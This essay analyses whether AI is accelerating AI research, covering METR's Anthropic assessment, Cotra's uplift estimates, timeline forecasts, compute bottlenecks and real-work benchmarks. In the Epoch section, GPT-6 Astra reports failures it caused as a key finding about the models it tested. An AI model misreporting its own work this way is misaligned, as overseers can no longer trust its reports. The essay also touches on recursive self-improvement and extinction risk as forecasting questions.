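A temporary speed-up would still leave a permanent lead. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years, but it would grow about 116-fold if the doubling time halved for that period. If the old pace then returned, models would stay roughly two years ahead of the old trend line, so a forecast that went back to that line would be badly wrong, as would one that extended the faster trend.

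The slowdown has not shown up so far. The November time horizons and Fable 5.2's score both suggest that the fast pace continued through 2026. But one explanation of Fable 5.2 is compatible with a one-off gain. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that what looked like two industry-wide speed-ups were separate speed-ups at two companies. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, from a higher starting pace, and then took the lead. The second speed-up might have happened because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived later at Anthropic, rather than because AI was helping to build AI.

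Epoch's scores broadly support the timing. Anthropic's best models gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 24 a year from then to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's gained about 6 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, its last major model without reasoning, and about 15 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. These rates depend on which models one compares, and they show that each company's pace rose but not how long it will stay high.

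Even a full return to the old pace would take time to detect. If the doubling time went from 129 days back to seven months, the time horizon would grow 3.3-fold in the following year instead of 7.1-fold. The difference, about a factor of two, is well within METR's margin of error for a single model, so a slowdown that began in early 2027 might not be obvious until 2028.

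## What becomes of the forecast when AI speeds up AI research?

The curves in the last section extend past growth without accounting for what produced it. Researchers produced part of it, and AI now does some of their work. Better AI helps them find better methods, which in turn produce better AI. This feedback loop undermines simple extrapolation because the past slope comes from years when research effort grew mainly through hiring and buying chips. If each generation of AI adds more to that effort, extending the old slope will underestimate future growth.

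Suppose that each year's worth of progress at the old pace lets AI speed up research by another 50%. After the first year, the next two years' worth take 8 months and 5.3 months, which is superexponential growth. But discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. If each year's worth of progress takes 50% more work than the last, the two effects cancel and the trend line stays straight. So the line can be straight even when the feedback loop is strong, and scores from the years before AI helped much with research can't show which effect will be larger.

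*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. The second stage is the most disputed, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which AI labour does not supply.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

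METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research inside a leading company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

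The main measurement is the growth of Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

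Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's pace on Epoch's public index also roughly doubled, which supports the higher figure for Anthropic.

It is much harder for outsiders to check why progress sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment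 favours an explanation that does not involve AI, and Anthropic redacted that explanation too.

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The 1.9 figure is therefore a reasonably well-supported measurement of benchmark progress at one company, while the 80% figure is the judgement of informed people who cannot publish most of their reasons.

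### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has four steps, each with its own assumption.

She first assumes that METR is right, so that overall progress has roughly doubled and AI is the main reason.

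The second step treats overall progress as growth in effective compute. If training compute is growing no faster than before, better methods have to account for the whole acceleration. Let s be the speed-up in overall progress, and let r be the normal growth of training compute divided by the normal growth from better methods, both measured in logarithms. The speed-up in methods is then:

m = s + (s − 1)r

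Training compute grows fivefold a year, and Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, so r is 0.70. Algorithms would then have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

In the third step, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important to finding better methods. She combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

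rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing at its usual rate, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes a labour uplift of 4 to 9, meaning that people work 4 to 9 times faster with AI than without it.

Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ones, while Anthropic has kept hiring at roughly the old rate. AI therefore has to provide more uplift today than when the acceleration began. She suggests about tenfold, which is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report.

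She uses "tenfold" to mean that every researcher gets ten days' work done each day, as if they thought, read and typed ten times faster. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and often duplicate one another's work.

The result is very sensitive to the speed-up assumed at the start. The table applies the second and third steps to several possible speed-ups, with r set to 0.70 and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

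| Speed-up in overall progress caused by AI | Speed-up in methods | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 2.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 3.0 | 4.4 | 19 |

METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of either 1.3 or 3, which imply labour uplifts that differ by a factor of more than eight. Cotra calls her tenfold estimate very uncertain. In the subtitle of her essay, she worries that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

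### New dates for a superhuman AI researcher

Four days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (about 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). By that estimate, the real world is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then forecast when a company will have a superhuman AI researcher, defined as AI that the company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

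| Method | What it extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing what to investigate, at a constant pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing amount of research uplift that each point brings | July or December 2027 |
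| Davidson's toy model | A loop strong enough to run without more compute | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Two rows give two dates each. For research taste, the date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. For uplift per ECI point, the date is December if the staff's own reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago.

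The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, yet two of them still point to 2027 because the faster recent pace is enough to get there. However, most of the methods share evidence. Both uplift methods use staff reports, several methods rely on Anthropic's internal data, and METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration determines which simulations pass the filter. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff were too optimistic, several dates would move together.

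The February date is especially fragile. The project's full model simulates many histories under different assumptions, and the filter keeps those that match METR's result. When Lifland and colleagues also required the histories to show AI speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because a higher starting point in May means slower growth since then. The filter also selects histories to which the model had given very low probabilities.

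After weighing everything, the update's authors all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

### Why the August model missed the speed-up

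In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the model and a simple version of it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were forecasting an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

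The simple version takes the coding uplift, subtracts one so that zero means no benefit, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the remainder's doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August, giving May 2028.

The same inputs roughly explain why the November result was such a surprise. After three months of growth, the coding uplift would be about 2.5. If coding is half of research and AI speeds up nothing else, the overall labour uplift is the square root of 2.5, about 1.6. Under Cotra's formulas, overall progress would then be only 1.15 times as fast, and only 1.35 times as fast even if AI sped up all research work 2.5-fold. Reaching 1.7 would take an uplift of nearly 5 across all research work. Ryan Greenblatt similarly predicted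 a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of the error highly preliminary and draw no strong conclusions. The first possible cause they list concerns coding by systems that fall just short of an automated coder. Their other results suggest two more possible causes. In the simulations that match METR's result, AI's research taste in September 2026 typically equalled that of a median human researcher, which is higher than the model had usually assumed. They also infer that each additional ECI point has recently increased research uplift by more than the one before. A model that held this relationship fixed would underestimate the effect of rising scores.

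METR's guess may also be wrong. If the true AI-driven speed-up is 1.3, the August model was not far off and the November forecasts overcorrect. The August update also shows that forecasts can change quickly even when different methods agree. It described as somewhat reassuring that three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for the automated coder, but less than three months later the forecasts had to be revised by a year or more.

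### A jump or a faster pace?

The AECI could also have risen because Anthropic moved to a larger class of model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* connects Claude Mythos Preview to leaked information about a model tier above Opus. If Anthropic trained it with more compute than its usual trend would predict, a line fitted through that single jump would look like faster growth, even though later models might return to a slower pace.

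According to Mowshowitz, a jump alone could still explain the results for public models, but the scores of unreleased models in METR's report rule it out. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump combined with a smaller speed-up remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the data fit quite well if growth afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. If AI caused all of that smaller speed-up, Cotra's formulas give a labour uplift of 4.3 instead of 7.3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against a very large one-time increase, though dprkay thinks METR may have meant only the change of slope.

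The commenter also noticed that Opus models alone had improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. At these rates the two lines would soon cross, so at least one rate has to change. Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, which would make a trend based on Opus alone a poor guide to the most advanced models.

If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got its boost from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, the pace has still doubled, but less of the speedup is due to AI. That delay could also explain the figure of 1.4 for all developers. If OpenAI had already sped up in late 2024, including its models raises the earlier rate and makes the later change look smaller. But the delay would not explain why METR still attributed most of the speedup to AI after seeing the redacted evidence.

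### Can researchers judge their own speed-up?

The staff's 12-fold figure is a weak check on Cotra's estimate because people can badly misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They used older models and had little practice with them, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed today.

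Anthropic's staff surveys have the same problem. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and objected that the survey it cited had a small sample, coarse answer options and a questionable framing. A separate survey in April found an average productivity uplift of about 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that, taken literally, a 4x uplift would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its current position and one in which it had no AI but every technical employee worked four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely.

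The amount of code people write is a more objective measure but also misleading. Each contributor at Anthropic added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and because code is easier to produce, people build things they would not have bothered with before.

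Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but AI's usefulness has made them harder to run. METR's follow-up to its 2025 trial found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, according to Lifland and colleagues' August post. METR thought these figures were too low because the developers who gained most from AI did not want to work without it and so were less willing to take part.

Cotra's conclusion holds even if staff exaggerate their uplift considerably. If the real uplift is 4 instead of 12, her formulas still give a speed-up in overall progress of about 1.6, and if it is 2, they give about 1.25. A constant exaggeration also has little effect on the trend. Survey answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so real uplift could have stayed flat only if people had become much worse at judging their speed. But the match between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is not fully independent evidence,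 because METR also interviewed staff and reviewed employee surveys before deciding how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

### Bottlenecks in experiments and compute

In the third step, Cotra assumed that Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew only at its usual rate. Tadepalli doubts this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). When AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

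If labour and experiment compute both grow by a factor of K, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the speedup and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to the added compute. METR's statement that training compute did not accelerate doesn't show whether experiment compute did, because companies use separate compute for experiments.

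The required labour uplift would also be much lower. For methods to improve 2.7 times as fast, labour and experiment compute would each have to grow only 2.7-fold beyond their usual trend, whereas Cotra's formula requires labour alone to grow 7.3-fold. Her tenfold estimate could then be several times too high even if METR's estimate is exactly right.

Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic was able to obtain that much extra compute. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments are not available for training runs or paying customers. If the company could obtain only part of the extra compute, the true uplift lies between the two figures. It is also debatable whether AI should get credit for compute that Anthropic added because AI had made its researchers more productive. The difference matters to regulators because limits on experiment compute would slow progress more if Tadepalli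 is right.

Economists have sometimes proposed a stricter bottleneck, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. For example, if half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest versions of this view, because progress has already roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. But if Anthropic moved a lot of compute into experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, the result is weaker evidence against the bottleneck than Davidson supposes.

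Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later. Some methods may work only in larger training runs, as the transformer's advantage over older designs suggests, and AI researchers can't discover and use these faster than the supply of chips allows. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Overall, Davidson moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting a runaway acceleration afterwards. He estimates that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

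AI labour requires compute, which costs money. dprkay cites an OpenAI graph showing that the company's researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were consuming about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes hard to sustain. Cheaper models could postpone that limit. Some of the speed-up may also have come from hiring, which two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR described as an important cause.

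### What Google DeepMind reports

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

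This happened although its staff were using AI heavily. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the same safety report. AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Together, these findings support the sceptics' view that writing more code does not make research proportionately faster.

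On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. He had newer results to draw on, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI could also speed up model releases without yet making the trend in a capability index steeper. But he gave no figure for the speed-up, and an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index.

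If Google DeepMind's report is right, the companies may really differ. Anthropic may have better research tools, may have moved more compute into experiments, or may have started from a slower pace. In that case, one company's trend is a poor substitute for the industry's.

### What 2027 could settle

Public scores should settle part of this question within a year. The table starts from Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 and shows what Anthropic's best model would score if the pace of improvement returned to its level before late 2025, stayed at the recent level, or rose steadily to twice the recent level over the year.

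| Anthropic's pace after November 2026 | ECI in May 2027 | ECI in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 12 points a year | 180 | 186 |
| Stays at 24 points a year | 186 | 198 |
| Rises from 24 to 48 points a year | 189 | 210 |

By May, a return to the old pace should be fairly easy to distinguish from the other two paths. A constant fast pace and a compounding one would still be only three points apart, too close to tell apart from a single model's score. By November the gap would be 12 points. A compounding loop would produce the highest scores, while a temporary gain from a larger model or from reasoning training would more likely lead back towards the old pace. These figures assume that Epoch keeps adding benchmarks hard enough to separate the best models. METR notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

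A steady gain of 24 points a year would not show whether AI is responsible, but the other companies' scores would help answer that. OpenAI had its boost from reasoning training in 2024, so late adoption of that technique could not easily explain a second speed-up there. If Google DeepMind's internal index also starts rising faster, without an unusual increase in compute, the case for AI-driven acceleration becomes much stronger. If only Anthropic's scores keep rising this fast, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes more plausible.

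Only the companies have the figures needed to separate the effect of AI labour from that of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company allocates its compute. If experiment compute grew much faster than usual in 2026, Tadepalli's account becomes more likely. If compute growth then slows in 2027 while methods keep improving at the new pace, AI labour must be contributing more than he thinks.

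People can also check the forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher without benchmarks. A company that had one would have little reason to keep hiring human researchers, and AI would be making major advances in model training without their help. If neither change has happened by summer, the filtered model's median of February 2027 will look too early. The slower methods could still be right even if neither happens in 2027, since the one based on staff reports gives mid-2028.

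All these tests depend on companies continuing to develop AI as fast as they can. A deliberate slowdown would lower scores whether or not the feedback loop is strong, and Anthropic expects its own published measurements to shift if companies coordinate such a slowdown.

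## Do rising scores mean that AI is close to transforming the economy?

Even if a forecaster knew that the best model of November 2027 would score 198 on the ECI, they would not know whether it could run a research project or replace an accountant, because the index only summarises test results. Predicting economic effects also requires working out which abilities go with which score, and which of those abilities would change the economy.

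### The unknown threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to match scores to abilities in advance. For example, people can extrapolate the fall in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token, but they have to run a future model to find out how well it plays chess. They add that nobody knows what level of perplexity corresponds to an AI that could kill everyone, and that finding out by experiment could be fatal. For this reason, the book doesn't extrapolate trends to predict dates.

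The objection doesn't favour late dates over early ones, because the unknown threshold could be just above today's scores or far above them. Plenty of room left on a chart doesn't mean that the threshold is far off. The objection is strongest for abilities that no model has shown yet. Once several models can partly do something, researchers can measure how that ability relates to a score, as Epoch AI did when it found that five index points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon.

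Even then, equal steps on a benchmark may not matter equally, as Lewis points out in *General capability* (2026). Lewis argues that any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and further improvement would be a bonus. But a bookkeeping system that is right 90% of the time still needs someone to check everything it does.

### Reasoning from the task

One way to think about abilities that AI doesn't have yet is to ask how difficult they are. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But where every model scores near zero, forecasters have almost no trend to extend. Erdil points to a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention programming, mathematics,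 image generation or question answering, which were all prominent AI abilities by 2025.

Erdil also criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Roughly, Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect 20% of tasks and that automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 30%. Since labour is half of the total cost, each automated task would become 15% cheaper. That raises productivity on those tasks by 17.6% (1/0.85 − 1), which is a gain of 0.8% across all tasks (17.6% of 4.6%).

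Erdil considers this reasonable if future AI is only a better language model, but he expects it to do many things that current systems can't do. As an illustration, if AI could affect half of all tasks, 80% of those were profitable to automate, and automation saved 80% of their labour cost, the same formula would give 27%. The result depends mostly on which tasks AI will be able to do, which has to be estimated separately.

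Erdil starts from the fact that the human brain can do the tasks that current AI can't. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first billion seconds of life (to about age 30), and AI training runs passed that total around 2023. Developers also have enough data for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and physical limits suggest that its search used fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

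Erdil assumes that developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on their own search and that this total will grow about 1,000-fold by 2030. He also assumes that the search is equally likely to succeed at each order of magnitude up to 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰, developers would cover three of the remaining fifteen orders of magnitude by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

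The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search needed at most 10³⁵ operations, the same method would give 60% before halving. Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors also applies, because a machine need not learn the way a brain does.

Erdil's reasoning has been better at predicting the order in which AI gains abilities. Evolution had far longer to refine sight and movement than scientific thinking, so he expected science to be relatively easy for AI. An influential economic study had instead treated scientific skill as protection against automation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

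### Tasks that need judgment

Most jobs include work that no computer can grade. For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

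Models have improved at designing evaluations. Recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But Faisal notes that there are only a few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

METR found the same unevenness when it tested individual models before their release. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On an open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

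METR (2026) found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks. METR based this finding mainly on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on five categories of its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch marked the results against the requirements it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October, the two best of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

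Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but produced a cluttered chart.

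A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may have met mainly the easier requirements. A task can also become automatable quite suddenly. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

When Hong reported on newer models in November, none of them met the employee standard either. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI, so the ECI was a poor guide to which would be more useful to Epoch. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. However, the top score rose 17 points in about three weeks, assuming Epoch's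 marking stayed the same.

### Real tasks inside AI companies

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used figures on its own researchers' work to examine how coding agents speed up AI research and where their performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

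A 46% success rate on tasks of that length suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks was about a working week. Familiarity with the work could explain much of the difference. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. If the same ratio applies here, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an experienced employee about 2 to 8 hours. The two results would then be compatible if OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own researchers would take.

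The gap looks larger at a higher success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on real work. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, or about 9 hours and 6 hours. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high for both companies.

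One objection, which Ramez Naam discusses, is that some of the tasks employees give to AI are impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible regardless of length, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with the slope METR found for Opus 4.6, these impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of ten, but the 50% horizon by less than half.

Naam's evidence on growth is harder to explain away. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Unfamiliar work or a fixed share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth, but a change in the tasks could slow it. An earlier OpenAI post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex work and succeeding more often. If researchers give agents harder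 tasks as the models improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models' ability. Four months of data can't show how much of the slow growth this explains.

### Passing tests and finishing work

Even in software, AI-written code that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR published a note finding that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites the note as part of its work on how benchmark success translates into real-world impact. Automated tests check whether code behaves as expected, but maintainers also have to read the code and keep it working for years, so they can have good reasons to reject a change that passes.

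METR's trials with software developers directly measured how AI affected their working time. In the early-2025 trial, AI slowed developers down, by 19% according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Time horizons were already rising quickly by then, so benchmark progress was compatible with a loss of productivity in practice. By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that more recent models sped developers up meaningfully.

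METR could not say how large the speed-up was, because some developers were reluctant to work without AI and many now ran several agents at once. A developer who completes three tasks side by side in an hour has done three times as much work as before, even if each task still takes an hour.

### The case that the gap will close

Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that sceptics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. One of his examples is LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark compares their scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tests of Claude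 Opus 5.5 in September.

Other examples are closer to ordinary office work. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later he said agents were doing work in hours or days that used to take people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months.

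Todd explains this progress by arguing that verifiability is a matter of degree. A lawyer can grade a contract, for instance, but more slowly than a computer can run a software test, so the usual training methods still work but take longer. Skills learned on verifiable tasks also partly carry over to harder-to-verify ones. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

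His evidence counts against the claim that AI is improving only at mathematics and coding. The evidence is weaker for the hardest kinds of judgment, because benchmarks cover only work that someone has found a way to score. LMCA, for example, tests whether a model rates arguments as experts do, not whether it can produce a good new one. Rising sales show that customers find AI useful, but those customers may still be checking everything it produces.

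AI scores have risen very quickly even on tests designed to be hard for AI. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

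ARC-AGI-3 stopped being a barrier within eight months, when GPT-6.2 Astra solved its puzzles. But the same model met only 65% of Epoch's requirements that month, so solving the puzzles did not mean it could do an employee's job competently.

Todd also argues that AI may not need to become good at most jobs before it transforms them. If existing trends continue for four more years, AI will probably become superhuman at many tasks that are hard to verify, but a more efficient learning algorithm could make that happen sooner. Finding such an algorithm is probably a verifiable task, since researchers can measure how well a model learns. He thinks it could happen in as little as a year. Drawing on METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz similarly argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

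This argument depends on how far trial and error can replace judgment in AI research. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in a large model, AI can test thousands of ideas and keep the best. But if promising ideas have to be tested in large training runs, a company can try only a few, and choosing them takes the kind of judgment that models still lack. GPT-6 Astra made a mistake of this kind at Epoch when it misread its own failed runs. Even a superhuman AI researcher might change the economy slowly if institutions limit how fast it can change.

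### What would count as a sign?

Forecasters and their critics look for different signs, and several of them have not named a number.

| Source | What to measure | Level that would count | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 50% time horizon | 167 hours | About 40 hours |
| Hong and colleagues | Requirements met on real work | 100%, task by task | 82% on average for the best model |
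| Lifland and colleagues | What an AI company would choose | It prefers AI to a team of the best human researchers | Forecast for 2027 |
| OpenAI | Research under human supervision | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| If Anyone Builds It | No known measure | Unknown in advance | Unknown |

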